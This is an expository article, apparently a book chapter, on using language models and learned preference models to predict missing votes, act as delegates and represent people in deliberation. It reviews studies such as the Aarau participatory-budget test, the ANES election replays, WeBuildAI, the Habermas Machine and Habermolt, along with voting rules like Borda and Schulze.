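The most practical part of the Aarau study concerns people who don't vote. Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers to pick out voters with traits that often go with abstention: low engagement, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, recounted, then added simulated ballots in their place and recounted again. Their measure is the share of the damage that the simulated ballots repair:

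recovery = (match with simulated ballots − match without them) / (1 − match without them)

If abstention lowers the match with the full result from 100% to 80%, and simulated ballots raise it to 90%, the recovery is 50%.

Of 252 voters with complete survey data, 126 counted as having low engagement. When simulated ballots replaced 94 of them, recovery under equal shares was up to 50% higher than in the same test with randomly chosen voters. The advantage was about 40% for voters with weak digital skills and 25% for those with low trust. The gains in projects were modest. Replacing likely abstainers rather than random voters corrected, on average, 0.71 more funding decisions under equal shares and 0.47 more under the greedy rule. In the mock vote, removing the likely abstainers didn't change the equal-shares result, so there were no funding decisions for AI to correct.

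A bigger problem with the design is that it tested only people who had voted and filled in two surveys, not abstainers. Abstainers may want different things from voters with similar survey answers, and the study has no ballots from abstainers to check this. Majumdar and colleagues say they don't advocate replacing people who choose not to vote, and have in mind people who want to take part but face some barrier. The same problem applies to that group, because everyone in the test had managed to vote.

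### Errors that a whole group shares

Aggregation can only cancel errors that point in different directions. Suppose a model predicts the votes of 1,000 men in a two-party election and gets 150 wrong. If 75 errors favour each party, the simulated vote share is exactly right. If 125 favour the Republicans and 25 favour the Democrats, individual accuracy is still 85%, but the simulated Democratic share is ten points too low.

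Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured how often this happens. They used 3,793 voters from the 2012 American National Election Studies, 1,978 from 2016 and 5,141 from 2020. Each profile gave race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. Two models predicted the votes: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each group r, the researchers calculated the group error:

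εᵣ = | simulated Democratic share in r − reported Democratic share in r |

For 2020, Claude predicted 84.8% of individual votes correctly, and its overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 points. But it underestimated the Democratic share by 10.6 points among men and 10.8 points among people with at most a high school education, and overestimated it by 3.5 points among women. The simulated gap between men and women was about three times the real one, and Llama exaggerated the gap by a similar factor across the three elections. The largest racial error, 13.5 points among Native Americans, is based on only 89 people. The gender and education errors are more worrying because they occur in large groups, in every election and in both models.

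This is consistent with the Aarau result. Suppose a model misses 20 of the playground's 30 supporters but wrongly counts 20 other residents as supporters. The playground still has 30 votes and is funded. Now suppose most of the supporters are parents, and the model predicts that parents prefer sport. It misses the same 20 people and adds nobody, so the playground has ten supporters with 10,000 francs and isn't funded. Equal shares protects a group's influence only if the ballots reflect what the group wants. Qi and colleagues draw the same distinction between random mistakes, which aggregation cancels out, and mistakes that follow group lines, which remain after aggregation.

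### Which details belong in a profile?

The exaggerated gaps come partly from the demographic labels. When a profile contained only a person's gender, race or education, Claude chose the same candidate for each group in all 20 attempts. The full profile weakened these stereotypes without removing them. For the 2020 election, Qi and colleagues therefore left out one attribute at a time and measured the errors across the groups defined by that attribute.

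| Left out | Model | Largest group error, in points | Mean group error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Claude | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 |
| Gender | Llama | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | Claude | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 |
| Education | Llama | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Race | Claude | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 |
| Race | Llama | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |

Leaving out gender improved the results with both models. Leaving out education improved them with Claude, while the small changes with Llama could easily be chance. Leaving out race raised the mean error by over 40% with both models. Nothing else in the profile accounts for how differently racial groups vote, so Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low. Accuracy never fell significantly, whichever attribute was left out, so checking accuracy alone would not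 have revealed this problem.

A blanket rule such as "leave out sensitive characteristics" would therefore fix one error and create another. An office could test against real votes to find out which details to include, but it would have to repeat the test for each model and perhaps for each election.

### Repeated queries, averages and instructions

Asking a language model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer is a common way to steady its output, but it can make simulated election results less accurate. Suppose a model gives each of 100 voters a 55% chance of voting Democratic. Averaging the probabilities yields 55 Democratic votes. Taking each voter's majority answer over five runs yields about 59 on average, because the majority exaggerates a slight lean. With 101 runs it yields about 84, and with 1,001 runs nearly 100. If the true figure is 55, the result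 from 1,001 runs is almost 45 points too high.

The error of an averaged estimate for a group can never be larger than the average error of the separate runs. Averaging one run that is 8 points too high with another that is 8 points too low gives exactly the right result, but averaging three runs that are 8, 10 and 12 points too high still gives a result that is 10 points too high.

Whether Qi and colleagues averaged each person's five predicted votes or took the majority made little difference to their results. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of people, so the two methods gave almost the same totals. For both Claude and Llama, group errors under the two methods never differed by more than 1.5 points. Llama's answers varied more, but using five runs didn't significantly reduce its largest racial error in any election.

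Telling the model to be fair didn't work either. Qi and colleagues told it to consider individual factors and avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. With Claude, the error for Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, and the largest error for any racial group in 2012 rose from 5.1 to 14.0. The instruction implies that a community has a shared preference, and Claude seems to have acted on this by making the groups' simulated votes differ more.

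A longer prompt that separated individual evidence from community representation reduced Llama's errors for the 2012 and 2016 elections by shifting the whole simulated electorate towards the Democrats, whose share had been too low. Men and less educated voters still came out too Republican. For the 2020 election, changing Llama's internal activations directly also shifted everyone towards the Democrats, but the overall Democratic share had already been about right, so the overall error rose from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

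### More parties, and results the model may remember

With more than two parties, keeping the probabilities has a further attraction, because it allows for people who might vote for any of several parties or not vote at all. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, tried this on the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 survey respondents, in Czech, and asked for each person's chance of voting and the chance of each party if they did. Each person then contributes a fraction of a vote to every party:

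weight for party p = P(person votes) × P(party p, if the person votes)

Someone with an 80% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing ANO, a populist party, adds 0.4 of a vote to ANO's total. ANO's simulated vote share is the sum of these fractions divided by the total for all parties.

The best models were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party, which Neruda and colleagues compare to good pre-election polls. But over nine party categories, that adds up to 22.5 points, so about 11% of the votes would have to move to another party to match the real result. The method also relies on individual errors mostly canceling out, which Qi and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt, at least for American voters.

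As with published surveys, the model may have memorized the result. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the result directly, without profiles, it was off by only 0.5 points per party. They don't claim to predict elections, and they value the profiles for showing what a single national figure can't, such as which parties appeal to the same kinds of people. GPT-4o, for example, placed the two main centre-right and liberal coalitions close together and ANO near the far right, much as Czech voters do.

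The American replays have the same weakness, since newspapers and academics have published how each demographic group voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Claude's accurate figure for Black voters might come from the profiles or from results memorized in training, and Qi and colleagues say they can't separate the two. The replays also rely on survey respondents' reports of their own votes, which aren't always true, and leave out anyone who didn't vote or chose a third party. But Qi and colleagues made the task harder by withholding party identification, so a pollster who has that information should get better results.

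Two-party elections also make group error unusually easy to measure, because a Democratic share that is ten points too low means a Republican share that is ten points too high. In a vote on 33 projects, a model could mispredict a group's votes on some projects but not others, and under equal shares each mistake would affect what that group could still afford. Neither the Aarau study nor the Czech one measured error by gender, education or race, so it is unclear how much a proportional rule would protect groups whose preferences the model mispredicts.

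## Predicting missing votes from a person's earlier choices

A model can also predict a person's votes from their earlier choices instead of a description of who they are. Suppose a resident has compared 50 pairs of street projects for the planning office and usually picked the one that helps pedestrians, even when it costs more. The model can use this pattern to predict the resident's 51st choice without knowing their age or education. Park and colleagues' study showed that earlier choices tend to be more informative than demographics. But the method needs some earlier choices from each person, so it can fill in the missing votes of a resident who voted on ten of thirty projects but not those of a neighbour who never took part.

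### Virtual democracy

Researchers first developed this approach for decisions that come up too often or too fast to hold a vote. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. In their method, which researchers now call virtual democracy, voters first choose between example options, and software fits a model of each voter's preferences to those choices. When a new decision comes up, the models predict how each voter would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.

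A car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second, so Noothigattu and colleagues merged them into a single model of society's preferences. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out that merging the models may lose a lot of accuracy. But it makes the choice of voting rule unimportant, because almost all reasonable rules pick the same option from the merged model. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) applied the idea of learning people's values to kidney exchanges, which match patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them.

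The most detailed example is about food. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose dispatchers decide which of several hundred organisations should receive each donation. They recruited donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. In a one-hour session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and the weeks since the last delivery. The software then gave each person a scoring formula:

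score = (weight 1 × travel time) + (weight 2 × poverty rate) + …

The software set the formula's weights to best fit the person's answers. Someone who kept accepting a longer drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood would get a large weight on poverty. The software could then use the formula to rank every organisation for every new donation.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 participants' formulas on 50 new pairs each. The formulas were right 83% of the time on average, but individual accuracy ranged from 56%, barely better than chance, to 94%. The scoring rules that participants wrote themselves averaged 78%. Ten of 15 people said the learned formula represented them better than their own rule. One recipient kept his own rule because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions, even though his rule matched 76% of his answers and the learned formula matched 90%.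 A staff member found that comparing pairs made her think about travel time, while writing a rule made her favour poorer areas. Individual accuracy can't settle which of these she really wants, because it is measured against her answers to only one kind of question.

The system combined the rankings with a Borda count that weighted votes by stakeholder group. Participants thought the people running the service should have more say, and on average gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes.

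Lee and colleagues then used 23 participants' models to allocate 1,760 past donations. The typical organisation received four donations, compared with two under the human dispatchers, and the most that any one received fell from 59 to 20. The food went to somewhat poorer areas, and the median trip was slightly shorter (5.5 miles instead of 6.15). These results are good for the charity, but they only compare the models with the dispatchers, so they don't show that the 23 people would have chosen the same organisations if asked each time. In the working system, the software suggests twelve organisations and a dispatcher decides. Most participants liked this because a dispatcher may know things that aren't in the data, such as where peaches are popular.

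### Which voting rules withstand prediction errors?

Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same system, asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the true ones. To answer this they needed a model of how predictions go wrong. They assumed that each voter has a true ranking, and that the probability of predicting any particular ranking for that voter is:

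P(predicted ranking) = φᵈ / Z

Here d is the number of pairs of options that the prediction puts in the wrong order, φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Mallows model, which statisticians usually apply to many people's imperfect views of a single correct ranking, whereas Kahng and colleagues gave each voter a separate correct ranking.

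If φ is 0.5, each wrongly ordered pair halves a ranking's probability. With three options, the whole predicted ranking is right 38% of the time. The prediction puts a voter's first choice above their second 67% of the time, and their first above their last 76% of the time. It is more likely to swap options that are close together in a voter's ranking, and these errors can overturn a majority.

Suppose 55 voters rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. The table compares the true ballots with what the predicted ballots would show on average if φ is 0.5. The example follows the design of the one in Kahng and colleagues' proof.

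| | True ballots | Predicted ballots, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer A to B | 55 | 47.4 |
| Voters who prefer A to C | 55 | 56.9 |
| Voters who prefer B to C | 100 | 66.7 |
| Borda points for A | 110 | 104.3 |
| Borda points for B | 145 | 119.3 |
| Borda points for C | 45 | 76.4 |

A majority prefers A to B, but on average the predictions give B a majority. The 55 voters who prefer A rank it just ahead of B, so the model often swaps the two. The other 45 rank A two places behind B, so the model makes the opposite mistake less often. As a result, A loses more votes to these errors than it gains. In a large electorate with the same proportions, the predictions would almost certainly reverse the majority.

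Kahng and colleagues proved that this problem affects every rule that follows majority comparisons whenever those comparisons form a consistent ranking. These include several that theorists like, such as the Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze methods. However small the noise, there is some electorate for which these rules will very probably give the wrong ranking.

The Borda count puts B first, A second and C third on both the true and the predicted ballots. Kahng and colleagues proved that if the gap between two options' average points is large enough, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The gap needed depends on how accurate the predictions are. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no two options changed places when the noise level φ was 0.3 or less. At higher noise levels some did, but the risk fell quickly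 as the gap in points widened.

This is a good reason to prefer the Borda count when the ballots are predictions. But a robust rule gives the same answer on predicted ballots as on true ones whether or not that answer is good. In the example, a majority prefers A to each of its rivals, and the Borda count would choose B even with perfect predictions, so its stability doesn't help someone who believes A should win.

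The theorem also assumes that the errors for different voters are independent and scattered around each voter's true ranking. That assumption failed badly in Qi and colleagues' election replays, where the models made the same kind of mistake about many men at once. It could also fail in food rescue. Some staff preferred to give to mid-sized organisations, but a formula that multiplies size by a single weight can only favour the largest or the smallest. Its errors would be similar for everyone with that preference, so adding more such voters wouldn't help.

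### Augmented democracy in Brazil

Virtual democracy requires options that can be described by a short list of numbers. Language models can process a proposal as text, so they may be able to predict votes on policies with no obvious features in common. Augmented democracy is the idea that each citizen could have a software agent that predicts their votes in this way. Gudiño and colleagues tested it on data from Brazil's 2022 election, in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from a list of 67.

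Their main test was closer to simulation by profile than to virtual democracy. They retrained part of each of six language models on the demographics and choices of half the participants, then predicted the other half's choices from demographics alone. Llama-2 7B was the most accurate, at 76.7%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 70.4%. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, the party-line rule that people back their own candidate's proposals was right 71% of the time, while all six models were right at least 80% of the time. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where the party-line rule makes no prediction, the models were 65 to 77% accurate. All six predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates, even after the researchers balanced the training data.

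For the group as a whole, Gudiño and colleagues calculated how often each proposal won its comparisons, which is a Borda score, and checked how well a small sample could reproduce the scores of all 267 people. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the scores. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. The predictions helped less when there was more real data, adding only 7 to 10 percentage points with a 25% sample. However, the share of variation is measured as a squared correlation, which would be 100% even if every proposal's predicted score were twice as far from 50% as the real one.

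These models are long out of date, and the volunteers were not a cross-section of Brazil. The study's most useful finding for completing someone's votes comes from a smaller test, also described in Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). GPT-3.5 Turbo improved the group estimate more when it filled in further choices for people already in the sample than when it added new people based on their demographics. Gudiño-Rosero thinks this is because the model could use each person's own choices. However, some models' consistency could fall below 70% when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, so an agent built on one of them might vote differently because of the ballot's layout.

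The dissertation, from October 2026, also extends the idea from citizens to political parties. It gives each simulated Swiss lawmaker the real lawmaker's parliamentary record from 2003 to 2023, then has those from the same party deliberate and write a joint statement. On twelve legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, the statements often covered more of the party's internal views than its official communications did, mainly for left-wing and centrist parties. This comparison does not test whether the simulated lawmakers would vote as the real ones do.

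### Filling in a consultation

Online consultations already depend on predicted votes. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write short statements and vote on other people's, but nobody can read thousands of them. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) compiles four consultations from the platform Make.org, with about 90,000 participants, 1.2 million votes and 22 languages. In the largest, on the future of Europe, 54,421 people voted on 4,366 statements. The average participant cast 16 votes, so over 99% of the possible votes are missing.

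Preference inference is the task of predicting missing votes. Polis, for example, fills each gap with the average vote on that statement before it sorts participants into opinion groups. Other systems base their predictions on people who have voted alike, or on statements with similar wording.

In a hypothetical consultation with 1,000 participants, 80% support a statement, but only 100 have voted on it, 80 for and 20 against. A model predicts the majority answer for the other 900. It is right about 720 of them, or 80%, but approval rises to 98% because the 180 opponents who hadn't voted now count as supporters. Most of the opponents live in one neighbourhood, Riverside, and a tenth of the people in each area have voted.

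| Participants | Real approval | Approval after filling in |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside (250 people) | 40% | 94% |
| Everyone else (750 people) | 93% | 99% |
| All | 80% | 98% |

A statement that divided the city by neighbourhood now looks like a consensus, so an official who saw only the completed votes would have no reason to visit Riverside.

Lequeu and colleagues propose measures that would catch this. They replace ordinary accuracy with balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on "agree" votes and on "disagree" votes. The model in the example scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. They then add three measures of the collective picture:

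- The approval rate hit ratio is the share of statements whose approval after filling in is statistically plausible, given the votes people actually cast. With 80 votes out of 100 in favour, the plausible range is about 71 to 87%, so 98% is a miss.
- Consensus distortion takes the group whose approval of a statement changes most, then averages that change over all statements. In the example it is 54 points, because of Riverside.
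- Community stability sorts participants into groups with similar votes, before and after filling in, and compares the two groupings. A score of 100 means that they are identical, and a score near 0 means that they overlap no more than chance would produce.

They applied these to their own four consultations and ten existing ones, including two from Bowling Green. The model with the highest balanced accuracy, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements, ranked fifth on the hit ratio and on community stability, and sixth on consensus distortion. A family of models that combines a statement's wording with voting patterns was slightly less accurate but caused much less distortion. Methods that copy the votes of similar people were also accurate but did worst on almost all measures of distortion and fairness. Across all models and consultations, balanced accuracy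 accounted for only 5% of the variation in the hit ratio and about 14% of the variation in community stability.

No model did well on every measure. A perfect completion should have a hit ratio of about 95%, and no model exceeded that in any consultation. The lowest average consensus distortion was 21.7 points, and the highest average community stability was 22.9 out of 100. Giving the models more of each person's votes improved accuracy and reduced consensus distortion but hardly changed hit ratio or community stability, so collecting more votes may not be enough.

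Some of the consensus distortion may be noise, because the researchers measured it by hiding some real votes, and two of the three consultations with demographic data have only about six votes per statement. That leaves very few hidden votes in any one group. The hit ratio also treats the people who voted on a statement as a random sample. If a platform shows statements mainly to people who are likely to care about them, a good prediction for everyone else could fall outside the plausible range. The comparison included only one language model, the small Qwen3-8B, and the researchers ran it on just three consultations because millions of separate predictions would have taken too long. A stronger model might do better, but high accuracy alone wouldn't show that it had.

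### Delegates for a series of decisions

Even with perfect predictions, majority rule can shut out minorities when the same people vote repeatedly. If 51% of voters always agree, they win every decision. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer and colleagues, 2023) criticises virtual democracy for giving majorities too much weight. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) responds with rules that take earlier results into account, including a version of the method of equal shares. Under these rules, if 20% of voters agree in every round, they should get their way in roughly a fifth of the rounds. Chandak and colleagues trained a separate model on each country's Moral Machine answers and had the models vote on a series of dilemmas. Unless the countries already agreed, proportional rules gave much fairer results than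 a single model trained on everyone.

Voting rules that take earlier rounds into account have a problem when people miss votes. One of them, Perpetual Consensus, starts every voter with a weight of 1 and adds 1 after each round, then subtracts weight from supporters of the winning option so that the average stays at 1. If the rule treats absent voters as approving of nothing, they never lose weight, so someone who misses the first ten rounds ends up with a weight of 11.

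In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned delegates could resolve the unfairness that arises when some voters are absent. They simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, who made 50 consecutive decisions. Each decision had five options, each with five features such as cost. A simulated voter approved an option if its weighted score plus random noise passed a threshold. When a voter was absent, a delegate estimated the weights from that voter's past approvals and voted in their place.

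Absences hurt Perpetual Consensus and a similar rule most. Some voters went longer without a result they approved of, and influence became more unequal. With delegates, results were usually close to those with full turnout and stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, when the delegates had too few real votes to learn from. Under plain approval voting, which picks the most popular option each time, absences sometimes made results fairer, because the minority could win when enough of the majority stayed away.

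The simulation is a favourable test. Each voter keeps the same weights for all 50 rounds, so apparent changes of mind are random noise, which averages out as the delegate sees more votes. The delegates also assume the same kind of formula that the simulated voters use. Absence in the simulation is unrelated to what people want, whereas in real life a parent who stops attending meetings after having a baby may have new views on traffic. As with the simulated abstainers in Aarau, the method covers only people who vote on other occasions.

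Real preferences can be inconsistent and can change. In the food rescue project, one volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, then decided while writing her own rule that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 questions after the rule-writing session to retrain their models. A delegate can follow such changes only if the person keeps voting. During a long absence, it casts the most votes on the person's behalf but has no new votes from them to learn from.

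## AI representatives in deliberation: one experiment and one public platform

An AI representative that only votes does its job if it picks the option the person would have picked. Deliberation is harder to delegate because people also object, set conditions and suggest changes. Suppose a resident would have told the planning office that car-free streets are fine by her as long as her mum's carer can still park. Her AI representative writes that she supports car-free streets, subject to an exemption for care workers. This doesn't sound like her, but she loses nothing if the final plan includes the same exemption it would have included had she spoken for herself. If the representative copied her style perfectly but left out the carer, she might not get the exemption.

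### What a representative must preserve

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat a deliberation as a series of steps. At each step the participants write something, and a mechanism, such as a mediator, turns it into the next stage, such as a draft statement. At the end, each participant gets a payoff from the outcome, for example how strongly they agree with the final statement. They compare three standards for a representative:

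- Same words: in every situation, the representative produces each possible text with the same probability as the person.
- Same effect on each step: for any way of scoring the next stage, including what participants write there, the expected score is the same with the representative as with the person.
- Same final payoffs: the final outcome gives participants the same payoffs on average.

They prefer the standard of same final payoffs, and measure how far a representative falls short of it:

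representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here π\* is how the real participants behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when representatives replace some or all of them. τ is the mechanism, ω is the final outcome, and Q gives each participant's payoff from that outcome. E is the average over many runs, and L measures the difference between the two sets of average payoffs. The formula takes the largest difference over all the mechanisms and payoff functions under consideration. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and zero is perfect. If the resident would rate the final plan 6 out of 7 on average after taking part herself, but 4 after sending a representative, the difference is 2. If the difference would be 3 with another mediator, the score is at least 3.

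Jarrett and colleagues argue that matching words is too strict a test, because much of what people write has no effect on the outcome. It can also be too lenient in practice, because a small mismatch at one step can change the draft, which changes what everyone writes next. They prove that a representative that writes the same words as the person it represents has the same effect on each step, and that one with the same effect on each step delivers the same final payoffs. The reverse need not hold. If style doesn't affect the outcome, a representative that makes all the resident's points in stiff, formal English delivers the same payoffs as she would. But it fails the step-by-step standard, because a step could be scored in a way that rewards informal English.

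The payoff standard also has gaps. A representative that gets the resident a plan she rates 7 half the time and 1 the other half has the same average as one that always gets her a 4. A representative could also pass while attributing opinions to her that she would find embarrassing, as long as the plan came out the same. If a mediator ignores her, any representative passes, even one that writes nonsense. Taking the worst case over many mechanisms protects against this last problem only if researchers test more than one.

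### The Habermas Machine

Jarrett and colleagues tested their representatives with a mediator from the Habermas Machine project, an AI system for finding common ground in small groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of the system with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

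*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works. Participants write their opinions separately. One language model drafts possible group statements (32, for example), and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method then picks the statement to show the group. Participants write critiques, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement. The system therefore simulates votes even when all participants are present, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

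### Replacing one critique or all of them

The data for the replacement experiment came from 1,662 deliberations among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Each group discussed a political question, such as whether to put a fixed tax on wealth above £10 million. Each participant wrote an opinion, read the mediator's draft, wrote a critique and received a revised statement, without seeing what the others had written.

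Jarrett and colleagues trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. They trained the models on 1,332 of the deliberations and tested them on the other 330, which had different participants and questions. For each participant, the model received the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and their opinions and critiques from other discussions. Adding demographics made almost no difference, and a model given demographics instead of the earlier writing was much worse at predicting real critiques.

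One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The small model without this training (fine-tuning) produced a critique questioning why the government wanted the tax at all. After fine-tuning, its critique was generic approval. The large fine-tuned model produced a critique that agreed with the draft but warned against a tax so severe that people would leave. This is a good critique, but it was easier to write than it looks because the model's input included the participant's opinion on the question.

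The researchers then had the mediator revise its draft using either the real critiques or simulated ones, replacing one participant's critique in some runs and everyone's in others. A separate model estimated how much the replaced participants would agree with each revised statement. Estimated agreement was significantly lower when the simulated critiques came from models that had not been fine-tuned, whether one critique or all of them were replaced, but fine-tuned models caused little or no loss.

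Another language model compared each revised statement with the one based on the real critiques. When the researchers replaced a single critique, even the worst model's statements had a win rate only 13% below the highest possible score. When they replaced all the critiques, the gap grew to 30%, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better than the others. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the first gap was small because the mediator tends to ignore outlying critiques. If so, replacing one person is a weak test, because a bad representative can score well when the mediator ignores its critique.

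It would also disadvantage anyone with an unusual view, although *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* seems to report the opposite. It says the Habermas Machine first weights majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, then gives minorities too much weight after the critiques. Both could be true, since a mediator might give weight to a clear minority position but disregard an off-topic critique. However, neither finding guarantees a particular person any influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that minority influence in the Habermas Machine is an average over experiments, and looks for voting rules that would guarantee such influence.

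The experiment shows that a model can take over one step of a deliberation without much apparent effect on the result. Every participant still wrote their own opinion, even in the runs that replaced all the critiques, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can represent someone who was absent throughout. Nobody asked the participants whether they approved of the new statements. Instead, a model estimated their agreement, and because it came from the same research programme as the mediator, the two may make the same errors. The formula also takes the worst case over many mechanisms, but the experiment used only one. Jarrett and colleagues intended their representatives for simulations that help to improve decision procedures, and they don't recommend using them in place of people in real decisions.

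### When the representatives talk to each other

Participants in that experiment never read each other's contributions, so one bad critique could not influence the others. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tests what happens when models replace everyone in a discussion. In the original study, people worked in small groups on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao reran 100 of these discussions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, using one agent per participant. Each agent started from its participant's answer before the discussion.

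In the 45 groups where every human posted, the humans reached full agreement 51% of the time. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, agreement across all 100 groups fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer without discussion, presumably because they were all copies of one model.

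Their agreement didn't mean they were right, either. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Models seem to behave differently on political questions, which have no answer key. On a subjective task, Shao's simulated groups converged too little. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones. But the agents started with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, then moved slightly apart, whereas people in assemblies usually move closer together. Telling the agents to adopt different personas didn't reproduce the human pattern. Polite, well-reasoned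 discussion is therefore poor evidence that the agents represent a range of people.

The effect of AI representatives may not increase steadily with their number. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in groups that had to agree on shared expressions. A few agents helped the humans agree on the humans' terms. A moderate share disrupted agreement, and a large share restored it, but on the agents' terms. These agents did not represent anyone in particular, so the result is indirect evidence about representatives.

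### Habermolt

The public platform Habermolt uses AI representatives outside the laboratory. Each user has an AI agent that learns their views and then takes part in online deliberations without them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

The agent first interviews its user by chat and saves what it learns in a plain text memory that it uses in every deliberation. On a schedule set by the user, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent the user. In each one, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences based on the memory. Users can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

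Agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation and propose statements that might win general support. Each agent then ranks the statements according to its user's values, and the platform picks a winner using the Schulze method. Users can edit the memory, opinions, statements and rankings at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result.

The interview already gives the agent a lot of influence. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. A parent may lean towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, and against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. In both cases, the agent could faithfully record a view that its own question had helped to create.

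### How the Schulze method picks a statement

Suppose nine agents rank three statements. Statement A would close the streets at weekends, B would close them all week with exemptions, and C would leave them open but widen the pavements. Four agents rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. This is a Condorcet cycle, so each statement loses to one of the others.

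The method in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) resolves cycles by also counting indirect victories. A beats B and B beats C, so there is a path from A to C. A path's strength is that of its weakest victory, so this one has a strength of 6, the smaller of 6 and 7. For each pair of statements, the method finds the strongest path in each direction and ranks the statement with the stronger path higher.

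| Pair | Strongest path from the first to the second | Strongest path from the second to the first | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 (direct) | 5 (through C) | A |
| A and C | 6 (through B) | 5 (direct) | A |
| B and C | 7 (direct) | 5 (through A) | B |

A wins because its only defeat was by a single vote and its indirect victory over C is stronger. The Schulze method always chooses a statement that beats all the others directly. More than 200 organisations use the method, including the Debian software project.

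Schulze's voting method suits Habermolt in one respect, because language models tend to write similar statements. Under some voting rules, a group can gain an advantage by nominating many near-copies of its favourite option. Schulze proves that his method is immune to this when voters rank the copies next to each other. The method does not protect against duplicate voters, and Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could distort the result by sending in several agents.

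The method is also sensitive to mistakes in the rankings. If one of the two agents that ranked C over A over B was wrong and its user prefers B to A, the correct result would be a tie between A and B. Kahng and colleagues proved that small prediction errors can reverse the result in some electorates under certain voting rules, including the Schulze method. Both Habermolt and the Habermas Machine apply this method to predicted rankings.

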